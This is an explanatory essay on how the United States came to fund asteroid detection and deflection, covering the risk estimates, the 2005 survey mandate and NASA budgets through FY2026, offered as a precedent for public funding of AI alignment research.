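# Planetary defense funding as a precedent for government spending on global catastrophe

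## The asteroid hazard and how the United States budgets against it

Planetary defense is the work of finding and tracking asteroids and comets that come near Earth, warning of any that might hit, and preparing to deflect them or limit the damage. NASA, the civil space agency, leads this work in the United States. It funds the surveys that discover most of these objects, and in 2022 it carried out the first successful test of changing an asteroid's orbit. The United States pays for most of the effort, but the aim is "protecting all nations", according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), a report by the agency's internal auditor, the NASA Office of Inspector General.

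A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit. At any given moment, most NEOs are far from Earth itself. Most near-Earth asteroids came from the inner part of the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter. The gravity of those planets and occasional collisions shifted the asteroids' orbits over tens of millions of years. By April 2025, astronomers had identified more than 38,000 NEOs.

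### What an impact would do

Damage rises steeply with size. An asteroid's mass grows with the cube of its diameter, so an object twice as wide carries eight times the energy if it is made of the same material and moving at the same speed. The energies and frequencies below come from a *Reference Sheet* for an impact exercise that NASA sponsored in April 2024, and the population estimates come from NASA's *Planetary Defense Strategy and Action Plan* (2023).

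| Diameter | Effect of an impact | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Average time between impacts | Objects this size or larger | Share found by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Major explosion in the air | 1 | 100 years | Tens of millions, including smaller ones | Under 1% |
| 50 m | Local devastation | 10 | 1,000 years | 230,000 or more | Under 8% |
| 140 m | Regional devastation | 300 | 20,000 years | About 25,000 | Under 50% |
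| 1 km | Possible global catastrophe | 100,000 | 700,000 years | About 1,000 | About 95% |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | 100 million | 100 million years | Within the 1 km count | Within the 1 km count |

On 15 February 2013, a small asteroid about 18 metres across exploded 14.5 miles above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs. The shock wave blew out windows, wrecked buildings and, according to the Inspector General, injured more than 1,000 people. The White House National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) puts the number of injured at about 1,600, and NASA's *Read-Ahead Information* for the 2024 exercise estimates $30 million in damage across six cities. No telescope had detected the asteroid beforehand. An object this size hits Earth every few decades, according to NASA's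 *10 Things You Should Know About Planetary Defense*, which fits the exercise's figures of one impact a decade for 10-metre objects and one a century for 25-metre objects. The explosion made the public far more aware of the hazard.

An asteroid 140 metres across would cause damage across a region if it struck. 2020 LD, an asteroid of roughly that size, passed inside the Moon's orbit in June 2020, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. The Inspector General's office reports that an impact would have dug a crater more than two miles wide and levelled buildings over 12 miles away. A 1-kilometre asteroid could do harm worldwide. According to the widely accepted theory, an asteroid about 10 kilometres across killed off the dinosaurs, apart from the birds, about 66 million years ago.

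The intervals are averages, so one impact in 20,000 years means a chance of about 1 in 200 in any given century. The estimate is also uncertain. Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, used simulated asteroids to estimate that an object larger than 140 metres hits roughly every 11,000 years, as Science News Explores' *Analyze This* reported. That is closer to 1 in 110 per century. If they are right, the expected loss from this class of object nearly doubles, and so does the sum that it would be reasonable to spend on preventing it.

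Searching for asteroids can reduce the chance of an unexpected impact. Astronomers measure survey completeness, the share of the estimated asteroid population that has been catalogued, by counting the asteroids in a portion of the sky and estimating the whole population from that count. Completeness is about 95 percent for objects above 1 kilometre, and none of the known ones is a threat. The risk of an unexpected impact therefore comes mostly from smaller asteroids, especially undiscovered ones large enough to devastate a region. As of April 2025, NASA estimated that it had found about 45 percent of the objects 140 metres and larger.

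### Finding, tracking and deflecting

Astronomers find near-Earth objects (NEOs) by looking for small points of light that move against the fixed stars. Observers around the world send the positions they measure to the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which keeps the global catalogue with NASA funding. Astronomers then predict where the object should reappear, look for it there and refine its orbit. A good orbit takes a week to a month of observations. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates the object's path far enough ahead to determine whether it will hit Earth. If an impact looks possible, governments can evacuate people, which may be the sensible response to a small object, or try to deflect the asteroid.

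Deflecting an asteroid is more realistic than it sounds if there is enough time. Earth travels the distance of its own diameter in seven minutes, according to NASA's *Did You Know…*, so an asteroid on course to hit Earth will miss if it reaches the crossing point seven minutes early or late. With ten years' warning, a mission has to make the asteroid gain or lose about 42 seconds a year, a little over a millionth of the year's length. With one year's warning, it has to produce the full seven-minute change in that year, which takes about ten times the push.

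The only deflection method anyone has demonstrated is the kinetic impactor, a spacecraft that changes an asteroid's path by crashing into it. The push is small, so the spacecraft has to strike several years before the predicted impact. Gentler methods, such as parking a heavy spacecraft nearby so that its gravity pulls on the asteroid, remain concepts and generally need a decade or more of warning. A nuclear explosion could deliver a much larger push much closer to the impact date, but international law restricts that option, and NASA cautions that even a nuclear device may not work on very short notice.

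Learning what the asteroid is like also takes up part of the warning time. In the 2024 exercise, astronomers discovered an imaginary asteroid in October 2023 that might hit Earth in July 2038. Six months after the discovery, the estimated probability of impact was 72 percent, and the estimated diameter ranged from 60 to 800 metres. The range was wide because optical telescopes measure brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. A spacecraft could determine the size by flying past, but such a craft typically takes three years to build and launch, and one that stays alongside the asteroid takes five.

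A government has to fund the search for asteroids before it knows of any threat. No known asteroid has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years, but a legislature that waited for a dangerous one before paying for telescopes might well learn of it too late for a kinetic impactor to work.

### How NASA gets its money

The United States uses separate laws to set an agency's duties and to fund them. An authorization sets the duties and may suggest a budget, but it provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, which covers one fiscal year (FY). The fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2026 began in October 2025.

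The yearly cycle opens with the budget request, the President's proposal to Congress for what each agency should receive. New Space Economy, a website on the space industry, calls the request the opening position in a negotiation, and NASA's recent history supports that description. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) proposed $18.8 billion for the agency, about a quarter less than the $24.8 billion Congress had enacted for the year before. Congress did not accept the cut. The Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress's research arm, lists a total of $28.4 billion for FY2026, though that figure includes money from a separate 2025 law and so is not strictly comparable with the request.

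An enacted appropriation can leave the amounts for individual programmes undecided. For FY2025, the NASA summary lists an enacted amount of $7,666.2 million for human exploration but no amounts for the programmes within it. The agency divides the money by theme, programme and project in an operating plan. It sends the plan to the House and Senate appropriations committees and publishes the final version once they concur, as NASA's *Operating Plans* describes. A small programme can therefore gain or lose money after the public debate over the budget has ended.

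Planetary defense is a small programme within NASA's Planetary Science Division, which is part of a science directorate with a budget of about $7.3 billion in FY2024. Its telescopes and test missions compete for funds with spacecraft bound for other planets. NASA conceded in 2023 that the division's other priorities, including several large missions, might limit planetary defense's growth. It added that the programme would probably have to compete for funds wherever in the agency it sat.

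Congress can legally impose a duty on an agency without providing the money to fulfil it. One set of congressional committees writes authorizations and another writes appropriations. A duty stays in force until Congress changes it, while the money needs a new decision every year, after NASA and the White House have chosen what to request. Congress can also provide money when an authorization act suggests no amount. NASA's 2022 authorization act suggested no sums for any year after FY2023, yet Congress gave the agency almost $24.9 billion for FY2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Critics call a duty imposed without the money to carry it out an unfunded mandate. Planetary defense at least resembles one, since NASA has had a legal goal since 2005 of finding 90 percent of the objects of 140 metres and larger by 2020, and it is about halfway there.

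Staffing is another measure of the gap. In 2014 one full-time employee oversaw NASA's whole search programme, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*. In 2016 NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office with wider responsibilities. By mid-2025, after its first head had retired, the office was down to one full-time federal employee, who oversaw fewer than ten people working part-time on planetary defense.

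### Who benefits and who pays

A global public good benefits every country, including those that did not pay for it, and one country's use does not reduce the benefit to others. Asteroid deflection fits this definition closely. In the 2024 exercise, the strip of possible impact points ran from the South Pacific across North America and the Atlantic to the Iberian Peninsula, Egypt and the coast of Saudi Arabia. A spacecraft that pushed the asteroid clear of Earth would have protected every country along that strip, and there would have been no way to exclude those that had contributed nothing. The catalogue of orbits is a public good for a different reason, which is that its keepers choose to share it with the world although they could restrict access.

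Public goods like planetary defense invite free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a search telescope costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion in expected damage worldwide. The world would come out $9 billion ahead, but a country that receives 5 percent of the benefit would get only $500 million, half the telescope's cost, so it has no selfish reason to build it alone. If every government reasons this way and waits for another to act, the telescope will be built late or not at all.

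Simple theory thus predicts too little spending on planetary defense, and perhaps none. Yet the United States has paid most of the cost, though every government had reason to avoid paying. *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), the National Academies' ten-year plan for planetary science, attributes the discovery of the known NEOs "mainly" to surveys with American funding. NASA also pays for the Minor Planet Center and coordinates the international network that would issue a warning. This may be partly because a single capable provider can be enough to supply this type of good. The theory may also have been wrong only about who would pay, since more than half of the region-destroying asteroids are still unfound and even the United States may be spending too little.

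The same prediction of too little spending applies to alignment research, which is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes methods for training systems towards those intentions and ways of checking whether the training worked. Alignment research is comparable to planetary defense because a method that prevented a catastrophic AI failure would protect even countries that had paid nothing towards it, and the work would have to come before the failure. Asteroids are a similar kind of danger, and a government did fund defense against them. If a legal mandate brought in that money, people who want public funding for alignment research have a model to copy. If something else did, a similar law might create a legal duty but provide very little money to carry it out.

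## How the risk was measured and written into law

Congress first asked NASA to study the asteroid hazard in 1990, and in 2005 it legally required the agency to find the asteroids that could devastate a region. In between, scientists estimated how many people impacts kill in an average year and used the estimate to decide which asteroids to look for. Congress put their recommended target into law almost unchanged but did not provide the money they had said the search would cost.

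### The first estimate

Scientists began to pay serious attention to the hazard in 1980, when Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact had ended the age of the dinosaurs. Politicians took it up after the asteroid 1989 FC passed close to Earth. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a society of aerospace engineers, urged the House science committee to support a faster search and studies of how to stop an asteroid. According to NASA, the House used its NASA authorization bill in September 1990 to request two workshops. One was to plan how to find asteroids much faster, with costs and a schedule, and the other was to study ways of diverting or destroying one. The committee thought it "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat".

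The detection workshop had 24 members from four continents. David Morrison of NASA's Ames Research Center edited its report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), named after a similar project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*.

The chapter *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* compared two kinds of impact. The larger was just big enough to cause a global catastrophe, by throwing up so much dust that most of the world's crops would fail for a year. The smaller resembled the 1908 explosion over Tunguska, Siberia, which flattened 2,000 square kilometres of forest. The chapter estimated how often each kind occurs from craters on the Moon and astronomical evidence.

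| Step | Global catastrophe | Tunguska-class explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between impacts | 500,000 years | 300 years |
| Share of humanity killed | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One person's chance of death per year | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Average deaths a year, worldwide | 2,500 | 150 |

With about 5 billion people alive, a catastrophe that killed a quarter of them would cause 1.25 billion deaths. Spread over 500,000 years, that comes to 2,500 a year. For the smaller impact, the group assumed that everyone within 5,000 square kilometres would die, an area of about 1/100,000 of Earth's surface. (The chapter prints the fraction as 1/10,000, but its final figures follow only from the smaller one.)

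Rare global catastrophes thus accounted for about 15 times as many deaths as the more common Tunguska-class explosions, and the group concluded that a search should start with the large objects. That conclusion holds even with considerable error in the inputs. The group thought that catastrophic impacts might be up to twice as frequent as it had assumed, or only a tenth as frequent. Even at a tenth, they would cause an average of 250 deaths a year, compared with 150 from Tunguska-class explosions. The group was less sure how large an object had to be to cause a global catastrophe. It put the threshold between 0.5 and 5 kilometres, probably near 2, and proposed to search for everything above 1 kilometre because the threshold was unlikely to be lower than that.

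Averaged over time, the catastrophe would kill 125 people a year in the United States, compared with about 100 killed by tornadoes and 50,000 by car accidents. The group called such averages artificial because no such event had occurred in recorded history.

At the existing rate of discovery, a nearly complete count of the objects would have taken more than a century. The workshop proposed six new telescopes with mirrors 2.5 metres across. In its simulations, they found 91 percent of the dangerous asteroids larger than 1 kilometre in 25 years. The search looked affordable, at about $50 million to build the network and about $10 million a year to run it, according to NASA's summary of the plan. Other countries were to pay at least half. NASA's proposed share was $47 million over the first eight years, peaking at $8 million a year.

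### The 1-kilometre goal

In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark clouds about as large as Earth. That month the House science committee went beyond the 1990 request for studies and approved a direction for NASA to "identify and catalog within 10 years", "to the extent practicable", all comets and asteroids larger than 1 kilometre that cross Earth's orbit. NASA also had to submit a plan for doing so.

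NASA gave the planning to a group under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers. In its 1995 *Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, the group estimated that there were about 2,000 near-Earth objects larger than 1 kilometre, of which astronomers had found 7 percent. The group kept the 1992 objective and looked for a cheaper way to reach it. Electronic light detectors, which the US Air Force had helped to develop, had become so sensitive that fewer and smaller telescopes could do the work. Two telescopes of about 2 metres, together with one or two smaller existing ones, could find 60 to 70 percent of the objects by the end of 2006 and more than 90 percent within another five years. With help from the Air Force and other countries, the search might reach 90 percent by 2006.

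The plan would cost $24 million over five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. The group estimated that if NASA went on spending about $1 million a year, astronomers would find only a quarter of the objects in ten years and would not reach 90 percent until the middle of the twenty-first century.

NASA did not adopt the full plan at once. According to a summary reposted with *Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on small asteroids*, Representative Rohrabacher, who chaired a later House hearing, chided the agency for not funding the search at the level Shoemaker's group had suggested. He noted that NASA had no trouble finding $50 million for the Vice President's project to transmit pictures of Earth.

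In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding more than 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than 1 kilometre by the end of 2008. NASA's press release *NASA Releases Near-Earth Object Search Report* presents this as the aim of a search the agency began, but *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, describes it as a mandate from Congress. Congress had pressed for such a search, but the percentage and date in the 1998 goal differ from the House committee's 1994 wording. Counting the goal as a mandate makes mandates look more effective, because NASA came close to meeting it. By 2009 astronomers had found nearly 85 percent of the objects, and the share has since passed 90 percent.

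### Why the next target was 140 metres

The quick progress of the 1-kilometre search raised the question of whether to look for smaller objects. In August 2002 NASA set up a Science Definition Team of asteroid hunters, orbit specialists and Defense Department members. It asked the team what size of object to aim for, whether to include comets, and what a larger search would involve, cost and achieve. The team answered in NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003).

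The team compared the cost of each possible search with the risk it would remove. It first estimated that the risk remaining in 2008, once the 1-kilometre search was complete, would be about 300 casualties a year worldwide. Waves from ocean impacts accounted for 53 percent of this risk, the few large objects not yet found for 30 percent, and smaller impacts on land for 17 percent. The team then simulated how well telescopes on the ground and in space would perform, allowing for clouds, moonlight and other hindrances, and estimated what each system would cost.

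It recommended a search that would remove 90 percent of the risk from objects smaller than 1 kilometre. The figure of 140 metres comes from that aim rather than from any physical threshold. To remove 90 percent of the risk, a catalogue has to be 90 percent complete down to that size.

The pattern of damage helps explain why the answer came out near that size. In the team's model, damage from ocean impacts was greatest for objects about 200 metres across, since smaller ones lose most of their speed in the air. Damage on land peaked at 50 to 100 metres but was a much smaller part of the total. A search down to the smallest dangerous objects would have had to catalogue about half a million, some twenty times the number above 140 metres, to remove part of that 17 percent. The team thought this possible with enough time and money, but for the next search it preferred to catalogue objects down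 to about 140 metres and use the same telescopes to warn of many of the smaller ones.

Warning time is another reason, as later simulations showed. Chodas and Chesley, cited by the National Research Council, modelled the discovery of objects that would hit Earth within 50 years. A simulated ten-year survey found about 90 percent of those above 140 metres, typically a decade or more before impact, which leaves time to deflect them. Astronomers would generally recognise the danger from a 50-metre object only weeks or months ahead, when the only possible response is evacuation.

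The team identified several systems that could complete the search in 7 to 20 years for between $236 million and $397 million. The estimated risk would fall from about 300 casualties a year to fewer than 30. Spread over 20 years, the most expensive system would cost about $20 million a year, or roughly $74,000 for each of the 270 casualties removed from the annual estimate. This rough figure understates the cost of saving a life in some ways. It leaves out the cost of deflecting an asteroid or evacuating the area, and a catalogue saves nobody unless someone does one or the other. It also includes "casualties" from smaller ocean impacts, which the team used as a stand-in for property damage because people can often flee a wave. On the other hand, the catalogue would remain useful long after the 20 years.

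### The 2005 Act

Two years later Congress adopted the team's target, 90 percent of objects down to 140 metres, and set a deadline of 2020. Both were written into the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, part of NASA's 2005 authorization act. Brown was a congressman who had long pressed the executive branch to catalogue asteroids.

The 2005 Act also added planetary defense to the permanent list of NASA's purposes. Congress declared that the country's welfare and security required NASA to apply its expertise to "detecting, tracking, cataloguing, and characterizing near-Earth asteroids and comets", to warn of the hazard and reduce it. The NASA Office of Inspector General singles out this law as especially noteworthy among the directions that Congress and presidents have given NASA since the 1990s. The 1990 and 1994 directions had asked for workshops, a plan and a survey with an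 end date, while the new purpose would remain in force after the 2020 deadline.

The Act supplied no money. In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, calls this the Act's major flaw. For the next five years, the search ran on less than $4 million a year. Even the cheapest of the 2003 designs would have cost about $12 million a year if spread over the full 20 years.

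Congress gave NASA one year to report on possible ways of carrying out the survey, from the ground and from space, and to recommend one with a proposed budget. It also asked for an analysis of ways to divert an asteroid on course to hit Earth. NASA responded in March 2007 with *Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Analysis of Alternatives*. The report drew on a fuller NASA study from 2006, which estimated how many objects there were and how much damage they could do, much as the 2003 team had. Congress had therefore set the size of the objects to look for, the percentage to find and the deadline before NASA gave it a recommended plan or budget, though it already had the 2003 price range. The report did not lead to an increase in funding, and Dreier describes the survey as sidelined for years after the Act.

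### The calculation in full

The National Research Council then set up a committee to review the surveys and the ways of deflecting an asteroid. Its 2010 report contains the clearest account of how the expected deaths are calculated. In symbols, the calculation is

R = Σ f × d × (1 − c)

Here R is the average number of deaths a year. For each size class, f is the number of impacts a year, d is the average number of deaths per impact, and c is the share of objects that astronomers have found and shown to be harmless. Σ means the sum over all size classes.

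Astronomers estimate how often objects of a given size hit Earth by multiplying their estimated number by the average chance that any one of them hits in a given year. The National Research Council gives about 940 objects above 1 kilometre and an average chance of 1.6 in a billion a year for each. The product is 1.5 impacts per million years, or about one every 660,000 years.

**Deaths per impact.** The 2003 team simulated asteroid impacts at random points on a map of the world's population. Three quarters of the impacts killed nobody, because they struck the ocean or empty land. In the model, deaths rise with asteroid size and jump at 1.5 kilometres, the size at which an impact disrupts the whole world's climate. An impact of that size kills a tenth of humanity, and the toll rises to all of humanity at 10 kilometres.

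The committee estimated that the risk from all size classes before the 1-kilometre survey added up to more than 1,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from the rare objects above the size threshold for global effects.

Once astronomers know an object's orbit and can rule out an impact for the next century, they remove it from the pool of unknown objects. By the time the survey had found about 85 percent of the objects above 1 kilometre, the estimated total had fallen to 91 deaths a year. If the total had also fallen by 85 percent, at least 150 deaths a year would have remained. It probably fell further because the largest asteroids, which account for most of the deaths, are also the brightest, so astronomers find them first.

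The drop from over 1,000 to 91 is the best measure of what the first survey achieved, but it depends on some weak inputs. Few researchers had modelled the worldwide effects of an impact, and the 1.5-kilometre threshold was deliberately cautious, since the main study suggested 2 to 3 kilometres. A higher threshold would lower the figure of 1,000 and make the drop smaller. The committee also explained that a survey does not make an impact less likely. It compared the search to looking both ways before crossing a street, which does not change the traffic but tells the pedestrian when to stop.

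The new figures also weakened the original argument for 140 metres. In the 2003 study, ocean waves made up more than half of the remaining risk. By 2010 some researchers believed that waves from an impact would break far offshore, on the shallow edge of the continents, and do little harm. Newer counts suggested that there were only a third to a half as many objects of 50 to 500 metres as the team had assumed. These two changes explain much of the fall in the remaining risk, from about 300 deaths a year in 2003 to 91 in 2010. The estimated risk from small objects rose, however, because new simulations showed that a smaller explosion could do as much damage as Tunguska. Such events might therefore happen every few hundred years rather than every 2,000.

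The committee nonetheless kept the target. It doubted whether the lower estimate for waves was justified, and it concluded that a search for 50-metre objects should not come at the expense of those above 140 metres. It also called for a periodic review of the hazard, because the 2005 goal rested on many assumptions. According to SpaceRef's *Report Examines Options for Detecting & Countering Near-Earth Objects*, the committee's other recommendations included continued support for the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which measured orbits precisely, and American leadership in setting up an international body to plan for an impact.

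The committee compared the average of 91 deaths a year from asteroids with 3 to 7 from shark attacks, 36,000 from earthquakes and 1.2 million from traffic accidents. Asteroids would rank near the bottom for public spending if average deaths were the only measure. The committee based its case more on how the deaths would be distributed, with none in most years and perhaps a billion in one, and on the cost of prevention, which it called almost vanishingly small compared with the rest of the federal budget. It also warned that people may not support spending on asteroid defense until there is a clear threat, even though they expect their governments to protect them.

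### The missed deadline

NASA missed the 2020 deadline. It had found 24 percent of the objects by September 2014 and about 45 percent by April 2025, a gain of about two percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 90 percent in the late 2040s. New telescopes should speed up the search, although the undiscovered objects tend to be the hardest to see. Dreier gives 40 percent for January 2019, which is higher than steady progress between the other two figures would produce and may reflect a different estimate of how many such objects exist.

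Congress responded with another authorization act in 2022. It directed NASA to prioritize NEO Surveyor, the space telescope meant to reach the goal, and to report every year until the goal is met, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General.

The two searches offer a rough test of how much a target can achieve without enough funding. Shoemaker's group estimated that the 1-kilometre search would cost just under $5 million a year. NASA spent between $3 million and $5 million a year on it from 1998, and the search reached its goal a few years late. For the first five years of the 140-metre search, NASA had at most a third of the lowest cost estimate, and the search fell far behind. The smaller asteroids are also harder to find, since a 140-metre asteroid reflects about a fiftieth as much light as a 1-kilometre one at the same distance. The 140-metre target had a much stronger legal basis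 than the 1-kilometre target, but this did not make up for the missing funds.

### Comets and the largest impactors

Some critics think the target itself is wrong. In *The Worst Case* (2022), Joel Marks, a philosopher at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, argues that planetary defense has come to focus on the most likely impacts, which could destroy a city or a region, and neglects those that could end civilisation. He worries most about an undiscovered object about 10 kilometres across, such as a comet on a long orbit. Telescopes would detect it at roughly the distance of Jupiter, and it could reach Earth in less than a year. Preparing a mission to stop it would take far longer, and only nuclear explosives would be powerful enough. Marks therefore wants nuclear devices ready for launch, or already in space, before any comet appears.

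This criticism of the size limit is only partly fair. The 140-metre limit is a minimum, so any search that reaches it will also find the larger asteroids still missing, and NASA had begun with the largest. The 2003 team did, however, leave out comets on purpose. Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, so most are too far away to see during any survey, and astronomers cannot build up a catalogue of them. The team estimated that they come close to Earth about a hundredth as often as asteroids and account for about 1 percent of the risk. It preferred to spend a limited budget on asteroids, and noted that the same telescopes would give at least some months' warning of most threatening comets.

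Marks replies that risk depends on the damage an impact does as well as its frequency. He cites Nuth and colleagues, who say a comet may carry more than 100 times the energy of a typical threatening asteroid, which would make up for its rarity. But deaths do not rise in proportion to energy, because the world's population limits how many people an impact can kill. By the committee's figures, a 10-kilometre object strikes about once in 100 million years. If it killed all 7 billion people then alive, the average would be 70 deaths a year, less than a tenth of the total before the first survey. The decision to start with asteroids was sound by the measure the official studies used.

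The main disagreement is whether deaths are the right measure. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, and the official estimates leave those lives out. Marks uses a calculation by Matheny, another writer on extinction risk, to show how much this matters. Ten billion people living for another 1,000 years make 10 trillion years of life, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by impact in the next century is an expected loss of 10 million years. A defense that cost $20 billion and did not always work would cost about $4,000 for each year of life saved, while American health programmes commonly accept $100,000. Counting only the people alive at the time, with perhaps 40 years left to each, raises the cost about 25-fold to roughly $100,000, which would barely justify the project.

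Marks also stresses that nobody knows when the next giant impact will come, so it could be next year. That is true, but the one-in-a-million figure already includes that possibility, because an event that strikes at random, on average once in 100 million years, is just as unlikely next year as in any other.

His objection will grow stronger as the asteroid surveys succeed. One percent of the original risk is about 10 deaths a year, a small part of a total above 1,000. Cataloguing asteroids removes most of the other risk but leaves those 10 deaths, and the National Research Council expected that comets might dominate the remaining unknown threat once the 140-metre survey was complete. More searching of the same kind would do little about comets. Governments would then have to decide whether to keep nuclear devices ready, which Marks concedes are themselves dangerous. If the chance of an extinction-size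 impact is one in a million per century, a standing nuclear defense would make people safer only if it added a smaller risk than that of a war or accident on the same scale.

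## What raised the budget after 2009

In FY2009 NASA spent $3.7 million on planetary defense, about 0.02 percent of its budget. Ten years later it spent $157 million, 42 times as much, and by FY2024 close to $300 million. The danger had not changed, and the 2005 target had been law throughout. Four explanations for the growth are plausible: Congress's mandates finally took effect, particular events alarmed politicians, the search became useful to larger NASA programmes, or a new office and budget line helped planetary defense compete for funds. Each would have raised spending at different times, so the budget record can be used to test them.

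### The budget year by year

The figures up to FY2019 come from Dreier. All amounts are in millions of dollars and include no adjustment for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Actual | Actual minus request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | −0.8 |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | +2.0 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | −13.0 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 0 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0 |
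| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | +10.0 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | +26.0 |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | +7.0 |
| 2022 | — | About 150 | — |
| 2023 | — | 135.5 | — |
| 2024 | About 250 | 296.7 | About +47 |
| 2026 | 304.2 | 300.0 for NEO Surveyor alone | +33.7 for NEO Surveyor |

Dreier published his table in September 2019, so his entries from FY2020 onwards are proposals or projections. The approximate figure for FY2022 comes from Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*, the one for FY2023 from the NASA Office of Inspector General, and the FY2024 total and FY2026 request from NASA. The FY2024 request adds two numbers from The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*, $209.7 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope and about $40 million for ground-based observations. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) gives the amount Congress enacted for NEO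 Surveyor in FY2026. FY2025 is missing because NASA's summary has no amounts for individual science programmes that year, though Congress held the agency's overall funding at about the FY2024 level.

Sources differ slightly even on settled years. SpaceNews (2019) reported $150 million for FY2019, $7 million less than Dreier's figure. Recent budgets are harder to follow because the FY2027 request does not list what NASA spent in earlier years (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) confirms that the request can be compared with earlier years only at the level of NASA's main accounts. FY2027 began under a stopgap law that kept funding flat, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported that the House committee's full-year bill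 would give NEO Surveyor $283.7 million.

Until FY2015 the whole budget paid for finding and studying asteroids, mostly with ground-based telescopes. From FY2016 to FY2019 the budget rose by $107 million, and $91.6 million of that went to DART, the spacecraft that NASA later crashed into an asteroid. In FY2024 NEO Surveyor received $255.7 million, leaving $41.0 million for everything else. That was almost exactly what the whole programme had received ten years earlier, though inflation meant it bought less.

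Astronomers found nearly 500 new objects of 140 metres or larger in 2014 and about 400 in 2024, although the total budget grew sevenfold between those years. The remaining objects are harder to find, but the equipment is also ageing. The Inspector General's office reported that the survey telescopes were more than 21 years old on average and that Pan-STARRS, one of the two main surveys, had two old cameras that needed replacing. Most of the new money does not yet produce discoveries, though this may change once NEO Surveyor is in space.

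### The mandate and the five-year wait

The increase did not appear in the first budget or two after the 2005 Act, as it should have if the Act had brought in money by itself. From FY2008 to FY2010 the White House requested about $4 million a year. Congress could have added money to pay for its own target, but the programme never received more than $2 million above a request in those years. Dreier notes that the travel budget for NASA's headquarters staff was larger than the programme's budget.

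The White House made its first large request in early 2010, for FY2011. That winter, the National Research Council published its review of the search, which included examples of what larger budgets would achieve. Dreier credits the review with helping to lay the scientific and policy foundations for the increase, and NASA cited it in the request. It is therefore plausible that the mandate led to the review and the review to the increase, but this took five of the fifteen years that Congress had allowed for the whole survey. It also produced only $7.8 million in FY2011, little more than a third of what the White House had requested.

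The Inspector General's office similarly concluded, in its review of the missed deadline, that NASA had not funded the search adequately despite direction from Congress, public support, several National Academies studies and a national plan.

### What Chelyabinsk and 2024 YR4 did to funding

According to Dreier, the White House had already settled on a budget of $40.5 million for FY2014, up from $20.5 million, when an asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in February 2013. Dreier thinks the explosion helped the programme but didn't cause the increase.

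Congress still had to provide the money, and the Chelyabinsk explosion could have made that easier. The programme had lost most of its requested increase in FY2011 but received its full request in FY2014. However, it had also received its full request in FY2012 and FY2013, when the explosion was not a factor. The FY2015 request is a better test of the explosion's effect because it was the first that the White House prepared entirely afterward. It was for $40 million, slightly less than the year before.

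Asteroid 2024 YR4 is a second test case. NASA's monitoring system found that the asteroid might hit Earth on 22 December 2032, and the estimated probability passed 1 percent in January 2025. NASA policy requires the agency to alert the rest of the government when any object larger than 10 metres reaches that level. NASA also notified the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs. In February, further observations showed that the chance of an impact in the next century was negligible.

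Three months later, the administration requested $304.2 million for planetary defense in FY2026, 2.5 percent more than NASA had allotted in FY2024. NEO Surveyor accounted for the entire increase. Funding for everything else, including the kind of work that had found 2024 YR4 and then ruled out an impact, would fall from $41.0 million to $38.0 million. The administration also proposed ending OSIRIS-APEX, a mission to study the asteroid Apophis after it passes close to Earth in 2029.

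The request would have cut NASA's science budget by 47 percent but included a small increase for planetary defense. The administration seems to have favored missions that were close to launch, though the scare may also have protected planetary defense from a cut. The same request raised funding by 37 percent for Dragonfly, a spacecraft bound for Saturn's moon Titan that has nothing to do with asteroid impacts. Dreier observed that the following year's request funded NEO Surveyor, Dragonfly and a large space telescope, all of them close to launch.

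Congress gave NEO Surveyor $33.7 million more than requested, but it rejected almost all the proposed cuts to NASA in the same law, so the increase was not a specific response to 2024 YR4. An earlier FY2026 appropriations bill would have provided $341 million for planetary defense, including $300 million for NEO Surveyor, according to AGU (2025). That would have left $41 million for the rest of the programme, the same as before the scare.

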